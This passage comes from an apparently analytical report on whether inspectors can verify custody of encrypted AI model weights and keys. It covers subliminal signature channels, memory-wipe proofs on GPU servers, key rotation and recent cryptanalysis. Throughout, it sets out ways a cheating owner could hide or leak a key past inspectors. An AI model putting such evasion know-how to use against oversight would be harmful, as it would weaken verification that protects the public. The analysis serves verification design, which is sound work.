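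*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with one hidden bit. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The host country decrypts what it receives, finds the expected message and passes it on. The receiver also works out which key the sender used, and so learns one more bit.

Some signature schemes leave much more room, because the signer picks a fresh random number each time. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, the public values are a prime $p$ and a number $\omega$, and the signer has a secret $u$. To sign a message $m$:

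1. The signer picks a random number $r$ and computes $x = \omega^r \bmod p$.
2. The signer finds the $y$ that satisfies $m = ux + ry \pmod{p-1}$.
3. The signature is the pair $(x, y)$, which anyone can check with the signer's public key.

To send a hidden message $m^*$, the signer uses it in place of $r$. The signature still passes every check. An accomplice who knows $u$ recovers the hidden message by computing

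$$m^* = y^{-1}(m - ux) \pmod{p-1}.$$

The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons reported that by 1998 the room for a hidden message in the most popular signature schemes had grown from a couple of bits per signature to a couple of hundred, roughly the size of a content key.

Some of the historical details are uncertain, though the mathematics does not depend on them. Klaus Schmeh (ScienceBlogs, 2018) reports that the US National Security Agency accepted the attack in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. He also relays a reader's doubt that the SALT II arms treaty limited Minuteman missiles in the way Simmons remembered. The United States never used the scheme, and Schmeh says Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than to the flaw.

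Key custody could have the same weakness. Simmons worried that the verifier's equipment would send secrets back to the verifier, whereas here the worry is that the prover's chip will pass the key to the prover. Approved chips prove what they are by signing statements. If the owner has tampered with a chip, one signature could carry the key out in a message the verifier had requested and checked.

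A verifier can close this channel by removing the free choice. Anderson recommends signature schemes that use no random number. For random fields in network packets, Cankaya and colleagues have devices from both parties generate the numbers jointly, so that neither party can pick them. But a key can still leak through any channel that remains open, and a single use of that channel may be enough.

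Engineers usually rate a channel by its capacity, the average rate it can sustain over a long period, but capacity does not capture the danger of leaking a short secret such as a key. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is zero. For short secrets, they proposed a "small message criterion", which sets how many bits may escape, in what time and with what accuracy.

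For a content key, the length is 256 bits and the time is however long the model remains worth hiding. The need for accuracy gives less protection than one might expect, because a thief can guess missing bits. If 40 bits at known positions are missing, the thief has about a trillion possibilities to try, which is feasible, but 128 missing bits are too many to guess. A verifier might therefore tolerate the loss of half the key over a ten-year agreement, but that allows a leak of only about one bit a month. Moskowitz and Kang thought it impossible to eliminate covert channels from practical high-security systems.

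### Storing it

A key's smaller size matters less once someone has copied the weights to portable storage. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimetres and can hold a terabyte or more. Writing a terabyte at 100 megabytes per second takes almost three hours, but carrying the card through a door takes a few seconds. MIRI lists smuggling a flash drive in and out as one way to defeat its defences, and no limit on network traffic would prevent that.

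A key can be stored without electronics. Bitcoin users routinely write down 256-bit secrets as 24 ordinary words from a standard list, and a determined person can memorise them. Weights printed as hexadecimal digits, at 3,000 characters a page, would fill nearly 700 million pages. Guards who search everyone leaving a building might therefore find a memory card, but they have no chance of finding a memorised key.

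Even a fragment of a chip can hold a key. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes tests on a control device carried aboard American airborne command posts. Pieces of chip one millimetre across survived the explosive charge meant to destroy the device, so the software's designers stored all key material in two parts, more than a millimetre apart on the chip.

These differences matter when someone has to carry a copy out of a guarded building, but they matter far less when a government can hide the copy anywhere in its country. Inspectors already have no realistic chance of finding one memory card in a private safe, so their job is little harder if the hidden item is a slip of paper instead.

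### Searching for it

If inspectors are allowed to read the disks at a site, they are unlikely to overlook a large file of weights. It fills a visible share of a disk, copying it may leave hours of activity in the logs, and automatic backups may hold more copies to find. Common file formats begin with a readable list of the model's layers, and the weights follow recognisable statistical patterns. Most of these clues remain even if the model is quantized. A key is much harder to identify because it is just 32 random-looking bytes, and every computer contains many innocent strings that look the same, including other keys and hashed passwords.

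Inspectors with a copy of the encrypted weights could still find a carelessly stored key by trying every 32 consecutive bytes on a disk as the key. A one-terabyte disk has about a trillion places where the key could begin, so a computer making ten million attempts a second would finish in about 28 hours. But this search finds only a key stored unaltered, so it would fail if the prover had first encrypted the key with a password.

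The prover can disguise weights in the same way. An encrypted copy of the file looks like random data, and the prover can label it a backup. The inspectors then have to ask for the password, and the prover may say that nobody remembers it. So file custody also faces the problem of hidden keys, even without key custody. The file's size still helps the inspectors, because an agreement could require the prover to declare and explain every encrypted file above, say, 10 gigabytes, but could not require this for every random string of 32 bytes.

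Even an undisguised file is safe on a disk that nobody examines. MIRI gives a formula for inspecting a random sample of devices. If a fraction $p$ of all devices contains something forbidden, and each inspection would find it, then the chance that a sample of $n$ finds at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If one drive in a million holds the hidden weights and the inspectors read 10,000 drives, they have about a 1% chance of finding the weights. This calculation counts reading the right drive as finding what is on it. The chance is lower for a hidden key, because the inspectors could read the right drive and not recognise the key.

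### What a verifier gives up

When the problem moves from weights to keys, a verifier loses the egress limit and most of the benefit of suppressing covert channels, including the time to respond to a leak. A rule about unexplained large files also stops being useful. These are the strongest defences that depend on size, and the objection to key custody is correct for them.

But they protect a verifier only under conditions that few agreements would meet. To rule out a hidden copy, the verifier must have guarded the building and controlled the cap since before training produced the first usable weights. At Anthropic and in the SL5 draft, the owner controls the limits, so an owner under suspicion could raise them. If training finished before inspectors arrived, these defences came too late, and a verifier who accepts key custody gives up little protection.

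When the conditions hold, the verifier can keep part of the advantage by confining the encrypted weights as well as the key. A prover with a leaked key would then still need to get a terabyte of weights past the cap. But encrypted copies could no longer circulate freely, and the verifier would again have to account for each one.

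## Can a machine be shown to hold no hidden key?

Questioning a prover cannot rule out a second copy of a key as long as the prover has storage that the verifier can't see. On a single machine with a known amount of memory, the verifier can try to leave no room for a copy by filling all of the memory with other data. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure. The verifier never searches for the key, so it doesn't matter that a key looks like any other random string.

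Perito and Tsudik (2010) introduced the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* as a way to clear malware from cheap sensors and similar devices. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device overwrites its memory with these bits and then sends them all back. The two small routines that write and read the bits are stored in read-only memory, which malware cannot change.

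The data must be random because random data can't be compressed to make room for something else. Suppose the memory holds $n$ bits and a cheating device keeps $y$ bits of its old contents. It has $n-y$ bits left in which to record the verifier's string, so it can distinguish at most $2^{n-y}$ of the $2^n$ equally likely strings. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{every bit comes back correct}] \le \frac{2^{n-y}}{2^n} = 2^{-y}.$$

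A device that kept a 256-bit key would pass a complete read-back with probability $2^{-256}$, which is also the chance of guessing the key outright. In theory, then, this test works as well against a key as against a file.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier knows the true size of the memory and nobody has altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik remark that checking a device purely through software is provably impossible if someone has altered its hardware. The device must also keep "complete radio silence" towards everyone except the verifier, or it could get the answers from another computer. These assumptions are reasonable for malware on a sensor, but much harder to accept when the suspect owns the machine and could have added a memory chip before the inspectors arrived.

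### Timing the answers

It is hard to cut a device off completely, so Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced radio silence with a clock. Their simplest protocol divides the memory into $m$ blocks of $w$ bits each:

1. The verifier sends $m$ random blocks, and the device stores them.
2. The verifier picks one block number at random, starts the clock and asks for that block.
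3. The device looks the block up and returns it.
4. The verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for $r$ rounds, and accepts only if every answer is correct and arrives within a time limit.

The time limit is too short for the device to pass a question to a distant accomplice and relay the answer. Payment cards also use this technique, called distance bounding. Bursuc and colleagues assume that the accomplice has unlimited computing power and can communicate freely with the device between rounds, but not between a question and its answer.

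A device that passes the first protocol has provably overwritten all but a small part of its memory. In a second protocol, the verifier sends only a short random seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. In an example with 100 KB of memory and 6 KB of malware, a cheating device would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing 112 rounds.

Timing the test solves only part of the custody problem. The device can send its old contents to an accomplice before the test, pass honestly, and fetch them back afterwards. A proof of erasure is therefore evidence about copies only if it covers a closed machine or a closed group of machines.

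Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven of these protocols on three small microcontrollers, erasing only 2 to 8 KB. A laptop about a metre away acted as verifier over Bluetooth. With the fastest software for each protocol, the whole procedure took 1.3 to 31 seconds. Perito and Tsudik's method took under 3 seconds for 2 KB on two microcontrollers and 23 seconds for 8 KB on the third. The comparable protocol from Bursuc and colleagues took 6.8 and 29.7 seconds.

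Gil-Pons and colleagues chose 71 timed rounds, enough to show, with at most a 0.1% chance of error, that the device has erased 90% of its memory. Reaching 99% would take hundreds of rounds, which they consider inefficient. Erasing 90% may be enough to rule out malware that needs several kilobytes to run, but in an 8 KB memory the remaining 10% can hold 25 keys, and 1% can hold two.

### Wiping an AI server

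AI servers have billions of times more memory than these microcontrollers. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design (2026), reports experiments on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and estimates how long a wipe would take on a larger GB200 system. Sending enough random data to fill the roughly 500 TB in a whole rack would take two to three hours over an ordinary 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead chose to have the server generate the data itself from a seed.

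The server fills its memory with labels, each computed by a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output. The labels form a graph, and each depends on earlier ones:

$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the labels that feed into label $n$, and $\|$ means writing one after another. If the server has thrown a label away, it must recompute a long chain to get it back. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest number of hashes in such a chain and $q$ the number that the server can compute before the time limit. The test is secure if $q < \gamma$. Amodo measured about 40.9 million hashes a second on the server's main processor, or 40,900 in a limit of one millisecond, and set $\gamma$ to 65,536.

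This security takes a lot of computation because the server has to compute many labels that it does not keep. For 130 GiB of memory, Amodo's first design needed over 2,000 times as many labels as would fit, which would have taken 61 hours. Amodo then divided the memory into chunks with a smaller graph for each, and had the GPUs handle their own memory. With these changes, it estimates that one GB200 compute tray (a single server in the rack) would take 43 minutes, not counting permanent storage.

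Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1 TB solid-state drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but the speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, and the drive took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once should shorten this. Amodo is also considering wiping a system in parts and moving storage out of the trays, in which case the 43-minute figure would apply.

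The 24 hours that Amodo is said to need to wipe a rack is a projection for a single system with 15 TB of storage. Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB of memory unwiped in total, once it has built a minimal operating system for the purpose. The claim that it leaves more than 100 TB untouched comes from adding up, over a whole rack, the spare flash memory that solid-state drives keep in reserve and normally hide from the computer. A prover could store data there only by rewriting the drives' internal software, but an owner under suspicion is in a good position to do that.

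Amodo's time limit is meant to stop a server from recomputing labels, but it is far too long to stop the server from fetching them from another machine. In a millisecond, a signal can travel through optical fibre to a computer 100 kilometres away and back. Cankaya gives 1 to 2 microseconds for fetching data from a neighbouring server, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for reading local memory. A precise enough clock could distinguish the two, but he knows of no demonstration of this. Until there is one, the verifier has to wipe every connected machine at the same time. Amodo requires this even for the disks within one system, because the prover could otherwise move data from the disk being wiped to one already wiped.

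### One terabyte or one key

Take a closed cluster with 100 TB of memory, all of which should now contain the verifier's random data. If the prover has withheld 1 TB for a file of weights, each random check has a 1% chance of hitting a missing block. The chance that 1,000 checks all miss is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

At a millisecond per check, 1,000 checks take one second. The bound that Bursuc and colleagues prove for their simplest protocol is somewhat looser, because it covers cleverer ways of cheating than dropping whole blocks. Under this bound, with 32-byte blocks, the chance of escape is at most 0.2% after 1,000 checks and at most 0.004% after about 1,650.

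Suppose the prover withholds a single 32-byte block and keeps a key there. The memory has about 3.1 trillion blocks of this size, so checking $r$ different blocks finds the withheld one with probability $r$ divided by 3.1 trillion.

| Checks | Time at 1 millisecond each | Chance of finding a missing 1 TB | Chance of finding a missing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 63% | 1 in 31 billion |
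| 1,000 | 1 second | 99.996% | 1 in 3.1 billion |
| 1 billion | 12 days | practically 100% | 0.03% |
| 1.6 trillion | 50 years | practically 100% | 50% |
| 3.1 trillion (every block) | 99 years | 100% | 100% |

To be 99% confident that no block is missing, the verifier has to read back 99% of the memory. With larger blocks, it asks fewer questions but reads the same amount of data.

Reading all 100 TB in one continuous stream would be much quicker, taking about 33 minutes over a 400-gigabit link. But if the order of the blocks is predictable, the server can fetch a missing one from elsewhere before it is due. The verifier then has to rely on cutting the cluster off completely, as in the original protocol. Perito and Tsudik also have a version that avoids the long read-back, in which the device returns only a short checksum of its entire memory, keyed with the last bits it received. But according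 to Gil-Pons and colleagues, this version has only an informal security proof and needs the same isolation.

Another weakness of the seeded version, which Amodo uses, is that Bursuc and colleagues prove its tightest guarantee only for a cheating device that never guesses. For any other device, the proof in effect treats each label as $\log_2 m + \log_2 q$ bits shorter than it is, where $m$ is the number of stored labels in a graph. With Amodo's settings for the main memory, this is about 31 of 256 bits, so the proof does not exclude a device that withholds up to 12% of its memory. This is a gap in the proof rather than a known attack. To get the stronger guarantee for a 1 TB file, a verifier would have to send the random data in full.

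### Where a key survives the wipe

A verifier could in theory read back all of a machine's memory instead of sampling it, but no protocol fills every place where a machine can store bits. For a file of weights, a small unfilled remainder may not matter. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how small it must be in a 2026 analysis of ways to stop developers from keeping hidden checkpoints. A rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB each has 19.2 TB of GPU memory, and a 1 GB model would occupy 0.005% of it, so the wipe has to cover more than 99.99%. The analysis describes this as possibly impractical, partly because firmware, the built-in software of chips and drives, can keep some memory out of view. To rule out a hidden key in the same rack, the remainder would have to be smaller than two parts in a trillion.

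The program that carries out the wipe takes up more space than a key. The smallest that Gil-Pons and colleagues built occupied 274 bytes, enough for eight keys. In Amodo's test on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, its method wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Amodo aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on a server system, which would be too little for a large model but enough for up to 33 million keys. A verifier could inspect the program's code, but a prover able to write a slightly shorter program would have room for a key beside it.

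Computers also contain many small memories for specific purposes. The Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots, has a separate 64-megabyte flash chip for its startup software, according to NVIDIA's certificate of volatility. That chip could hold two million keys. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo lists wiping it as an unsolved task.

In a system built for key custody, some of this memory must survive a wipe, because an approved chip that lost its device key could not run the model. Amodo lists keys and drivers as examples of what makes memory unwipeable. The verifier must therefore leave a store of secret bits in each chip and have some other reason to believe that the store holds nothing else.

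Solid-state drives present a similar problem on a larger scale. Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, explains that a computer can write flash memory one page at a time but must erase it in larger blocks. The drive's controller therefore moves data around internally, so overwriting a file may write the new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) cites a range of 4% to 75% for the share of data that may remain intact after overwriting. Filling the whole visible drive should do better than overwriting one file, but it still misses the drive's reserve space. A few stale pages left there may include a key, even though they hold too little to be useful to someone who wants a terabyte of weights.

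Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish these protocols from permanent erasure, which has to withstand forensic recovery. They want to stop malware from running, and malware cannot physically take a drive apart, whereas a data centre's owner can do so after the inspectors leave.

This test can in principle rule out a file of weights, but not a key, on a closed machine whose hardware the verifier understands.

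### Destroying or replacing the hardware

A server's working memory is the easiest to clear. NVIDIA's certificate for the Jetson Thor lists "power off" as the way to clear all 128 GB of its system memory. The verifier could cut the power, wait for the contents to fade, and restart the machine from a source that both sides have checked. A hidden key could then survive only in storage that keeps its contents without power.

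For such storage, a 2019 presentation at the Flash Memory Summit, an industry conference, lists the three levels used by the US standards institute NIST: clear, purge and destroy. Clearing means overwriting. Purging a solid-state drive usually means giving it an erase command, which Dell's *Data Removal Processes for a Solid-State Hard Drive* says is built into the drive's firmware. A company discarding old laptops can reasonably trust that firmware, but a verifier can't, because the prover may have replaced it.

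Another option on Dell's list is cryptographic erasure, in which a self-encrypting drive changes or deletes its internal key. This takes seconds and avoids the difficulties of overwriting flash, but the verifier would have to know that nobody had copied the internal key, which is the problem the wipe was supposed to solve.

The remaining option is to destroy the storage. Inspectors can watch every drive and small flash chip being removed and ground into pieces less than a millimetre across. Drives are cheap compared with AI chips, so a government might well accept this for a cluster that once held a dangerous model. Trays without drives would cost even less to keep free of hidden keys, because the operator could load approved software and weights over a monitored cable after each restart.

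The GPUs are harder to give up. They contain fuses and other permanent memory that nobody can remove without breaking the chip. Replacing the GPUs costs most of what the cluster is worth. If the prover supplies the replacements, they may already contain a key, and if the verifier supplies them, the prover has to worry about spying. Cankaya's rule is that each side should distrust any processing chip it did not make, even after inspecting it.

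Destruction also doesn't stop someone from loading a key onto the machine afterward. The 2026 analysis of hidden checkpoints considers limiting each rack to 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a 3 GB piece of a model takes over eight hours to load, so frequent wipes could stop it from ever finishing. But a 32-byte key would load in a third of a millisecond, and an operator could also type it in.

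These measures also can't check a machine that the verifier doesn't know about. In their proposal for monitoring a data centre's cables, Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared computers "fully outside" its scope, and a proof of erasure has the same limit. According to the checkpoint analysis, past intelligence estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of up to 15%. The analysis suggests that computing hardware would be easier to count, but that it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its total into secret data centres. A cheating government would need far less hardware than that to run one finished model.

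## What does one hidden key unlock, and can changing the key undo it?

A hidden content key is useless without a copy of the encrypted weights and enough chips to run the model. The chips don't have to be approved ones, because anyone with the key and the encrypted weights can decrypt them on an ordinary computer and load them onto any suitable processors. Nine GPUs with 192 GB each would have enough memory for Kimi K3.

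With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", a prover can run a hidden model if it has

$$\text{chips} \land \big(\text{plaintext} \lor (\text{key} \land \text{ciphertext})\big).$$

Someone with a device key can recover the content key if they also have the package that locks the content key for that device. The package is easy to get because it normally travels with the encrypted weights. A device key can also expose more than a content key, which opens only one model, because it unlocks every model that anyone packages for that device.

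### Free or controlled ciphertext

A hidden key's usefulness depends on whether the agreement allows the encrypted weights to circulate. The table covers the case where the prover has enough chips.

| What the prover has hidden | Encrypted weights circulate freely | Encrypted weights under control |
|---|---|---|
| The key only | Can run the model | Cannot run it |
| Encrypted weights only | Cannot run it | Cannot run it |
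| The key and encrypted weights | Can run the model | Can run the model |
| A plaintext copy | Can run the model | Can run the model |

If the encrypted weights circulate freely, the key is the only barrier. If the agreement also controls the encrypted weights, a cheat has to hide both a key and a copy of the weights, so key custody supplements file custody instead of replacing it. The verifier can then tolerate some mistakes in counting files, because a missed copy of the encrypted weights does no harm without a key.

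The two barriers are weaker together than they may appear. If a prover had a 10% chance of keeping a key and, independently, a 10% chance of keeping the encrypted file, it would have both only 1% of the time. But a government that has decided to keep the key will try to keep the file as well. The right calculation is

$$\Pr[\text{key and file}] = \Pr[\text{key}] \times \Pr[\text{file} \mid \text{key}],$$

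and the last term could be close to one, unless something like an egress limit makes a terabyte hard to remove even for someone determined. The second barrier works better against a lone employee, who might memorise a key but has no way to get the file out.

The prover also doesn't have to take the encrypted weights and the key at the same time. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A prover could copy the encrypted weights in the first year of an agreement, when they are harmless without the key, and obtain the key in the fifth. Control over the ciphertext therefore has to start with the first encrypted copy and never lapse.

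A plaintext copy left over from training, or taken while the model was running, defeats both arrangements. Naskar tested the second possibility on a small NVIDIA computer without special protection. He used ordinary administrator rights to recover every byte of the weights of three small models from the computer's memory. Encrypting the stored file would not have helped if the computer had then decrypted it into the same memory, so his design decrypts the weights only inside the chip.

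### Why a new key doesn't lock an old file

The usual remedy for a stolen login key is to replace it, which engineers call rotation. This works because every login goes through a server, and the server's owner can configure it to reject the old key. Rotation works similarly for signing keys, since recipients can reject any new signature made with the old key once the owner has announced a new public key.

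Approved chips have signing keys too. Scher and Thiergart warn that if a chip proves its location to a monitor, anyone who extracts its private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A verifier who learns of the theft can refuse that key from then on, which makes it useless to the thief, but statements signed between the theft and its discovery remain doubtful.

If the weights $W$ are encrypted with a key $k$ to make the file $C = E_k(W)$, anyone with $k$ and $C$ can recover the weights on any computer, at any later date, without anyone else's cooperation. A developer who suspects a leak can re-encrypt the weights with a new key $k'$ to make a new file $C' = E_{k'}(W)$, but $k$ still decrypts every surviving copy of $C$ to exactly the same weights.

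*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with a program that exports encrypted files. The reader switches the program from RSA, a long-established public-key method, to ML-KEM, a newer one designed to resist quantum computers, then opens last week's file with its original RSA key. This is useful to a business that needs its old records, but a verifier would like the old key to stop working, and no change to the program can achieve that.

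Replacing only the device keys does even less than re-encrypting the file. The developer would make new packages for the same content key, so a leaked content key would still open the current file. Re-encrypting the file stops the leaked key from opening copies made afterwards, but it undoes the leak completely only if no old copy of the ciphertext survives. To establish that, the verifier would have to show that no undeclared copy of a terabyte file exists anywhere, which is the search that key custody was supposed to make unnecessary.

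Rotation does protect later versions of a model, but only if the developer also closes the leak. If the developer encrypts each version with a fresh key, a key that leaked in March opens the March version and nothing newer, so its holder falls further behind with each release. But if the key leaked through a compromised chip and the developer wraps the next content key for the same chip, the next version will leak the same way.

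The fresh key also has to be really fresh. Naskar's design uses a cipher in counter mode, which turns the key and a starting value into a long stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the weights by XOR (an operation that cancels itself when repeated). If a developer encrypted two versions $W_1$ and $W_2$ with the same key and starting value, the stream would cancel out:

$$W_2 = C_1 \oplus C_2 \oplus W_1.$$

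Anyone who had the old weights and both encrypted files could then compute the new weights without any key. Naskar prevents this by giving each model its own starting value.

None of this helps two governments that have agreed to withdraw a particular dangerous model, because they are worried about the old version. Someone with a hidden copy could also train it further in secret, so even a much better official successor doesn't make the old model harmless.

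### One key for every device, or one each

In Naskar's scheme, the developer encrypts each model once, so every approved chip receives the same 32-byte content key. If the key leaks from any one chip, it can open every copy of the encrypted model. If inspectors later find the key on a seized computer, they can't tell which chip it came from.

The risk grows with the number of chips. Suppose that 10,000 devices have the key and that each has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of leaking it during the agreement. The chance of at least one leak is

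$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the developer would need devices that each have only about a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, or would have to approve 100 devices instead of 10,000. The leak rate is only an illustration, and real leaks would not be independent. If the only danger were a design flaw that exposed either every chip or none, the overall chance would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many chips there were. But careless or dishonest operators are a separate risk at each site, so more sites mean more chances of a leak.

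The alternative is to give each device $i$ its own content key $k_i$ and its own encrypted file $C_i = E_{k_i}(W)$. A leaked $k_i$ then opens only $C_i$, but that is enough for a cheat, because all 10,000 files contain the same weights. The chance that at least one key leaks is still 63%.

Separate keys do make controlling the ciphertext more useful. A shared key works on any of the 10,000 encrypted copies, but the holder of $k_i$ needs one particular file. If the chance of also obtaining that file is one in ten, the chance that somebody can decrypt the model falls from 63% to about 9.5%. This advantage disappears if all the encrypted files circulate freely.

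Separate keys can also help trace a leak. The verifier could keep a fingerprint of each key and compare it with any key that turns up later. But a cheat who has decrypted the weights can throw the key away, and the plaintext is the same whichever file it came from. If the developer generated the keys, a match shows that the key for, say, device 4,217 leaked, but not whether it leaked from the device or from the developer. A treaty verifier can't rule out the developer, as a company looking for a dishonest customer usually can.

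Most of the extra cost is storage and transfer. Ten thousand encrypted copies of Kimi K3 would take up 15.6 petabytes, and each device would need a different download. Encryption is comparatively quick. Naskar measured 4.2 nanoseconds for 64 bytes on an Intel processor. At that speed, encrypting one copy takes less than two minutes, and encrypting all 10,000 in sequence takes about 12 days. Using one key per data centre would be cheaper, but inspectors could then trace a leak only to a site, not to a chip.

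### Getting the key without copying it

Perfect custody still fails if someone can work out the key. A government that could break the encryption could truthfully declare at an inspection that it had no hidden key, then compute one the next day from files it was allowed to have.

A scheme like Naskar's has two layers to attack. AES, a symmetric cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, protects the weights. RSA protects the content key inside each package. Anyone who breaks RSA can read the content key from a package and use it to decrypt the weights without breaking AES.

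AES appears secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's AI models found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The attack works only on a weakened form of AES-128, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker must choose $2^{105}$ inputs and have them encrypted. The encrypted weights of Kimi K3 contain fewer than $2^{37}$ blocks, none of which the attacker chose. Naskar uses AES-256, which has a longer key and 14 rounds.

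RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. On September 19, 2026, Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to factor an 896-bit challenge number. According to Eisele, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such attacks, attributes the year's records to faster engineering on GPUs rather than new mathematics.

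The best public method for factoring a large number $N$ takes a time that grows roughly as

$$T(N) \approx \exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

Starting from 30 GPU-years for 896 bits, this formula gives rough estimates for longer keys:

| RSA key | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |
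| 3,072 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ times | $4 \times 10^{18}$ |

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do 900 GPU-years of work in about a month, so 1,024-bit RSA is too weak to wrap a content key. Ten million GPUs would need about 100,000 years to break a 2,048-bit key, the shorter of the two sizes that Naskar allows. The September record therefore does not threaten RSA keys of the sizes now in use, but a better factoring method could, because the formula behind these estimates would no longer apply.

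In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet today. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the "post-quantum" standards, which include ML-KEM. Both companies nevertheless plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

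Most outside guesses centre on elliptic curves, a kind of public-key cryptography with much shorter keys than RSA. In an advisory of December 2, the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including every standard curve except the larger ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says a reliable source told him the same about P-256, one of the most common curves, but adds that cryptographers call an algorithm broken as soon as it is weaker than expected.

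Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new list might have looked the same without any discovery. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points to a detail that is harder to explain without a discovery. The advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems but makes no such exception for P-256, which is stronger by standard estimates.

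The evidence suggests a weakness of unknown size in 256-bit elliptic curves, but it doesn't rule out one in RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the company had received a briefing, and that he advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

### Choosing encryption for a long agreement

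A custody scheme that wrapped its content keys with a weak elliptic curve could switch to ML-KEM, but like key rotation, this would not protect copies already saved. Anyone with an old package and the matching encrypted weights could still open them once an attack on the old method became practical. From then on, the verifier would have to treat every model wrapped in the old way as exposed, even if no chip had leaked a key and no official had kept one.

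ML-KEM is the obvious choice for a new scheme, and NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Schneier was surprised at first by the rush towards them, since they are newer and less studied and so might be more vulnerable to AI. His worry has some support from Anthropic's finding that HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had only half the effective key strength its designers intended. The AI model needed about 60 hours to find this, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. However, HAWK is a different scheme from ML-KEM, and nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's later papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM describe new attacks, but according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), these would need a quantum computer and pose no immediate threat.

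A cautious developer can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker must break both. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which used to advise against such hybrids, now accepts one for key exchange. A hybrid also suits rivals, because each side could choose one of the two methods and neither would have to rely on the other's choice. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and restricted access to them, so another government can't be sure which ciphers the United States can break.

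Cryptographic methods are difficult to change once they are built into hardware. Garrett writes that most of the small security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. A chip sealed for a treaty might have to protect the same weights for a decade with whatever methods its makers built in, and opening the chip to change those methods would defeat the purpose of the seal.

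Designers could avoid public-key cryptography by giving each chip an AES key at the factory and wrapping the content key with it. The recent discoveries would then matter much less. But whoever wraps the content key must also hold the chip's key, so a second copy of every device key would exist from the start, and the verifier would have to account for all those copies.

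## Can inspectors witness a key's whole life?

No test can rule out a second copy of a key after the fact, but an inspector who saw the key created and has watched it ever since doesn't need such a test. This is the best reply to the objection that a key is too small to check. Organisations that guard important keys already make, use and destroy them in front of witnesses, in scripted key ceremonies.

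A key's small size makes it easier for inspectors to witness its creation. A device can draw 256 random bits in far less than a second, in a room that inspectors searched the same morning, and the whole key ceremony takes an afternoon. Training weights takes months. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, inspectors would have to account for 21.6 million GPU-hours and every checkpoint saved along the way.

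### The key at the root of the internet

The best public example is a key that protects internet names. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let a computer check that nobody has altered an answer on the way. The computer checks the keys at each level of the system using signatures from the level above, and it checks the top level using the root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, entrusts this key to its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the IANA functions.

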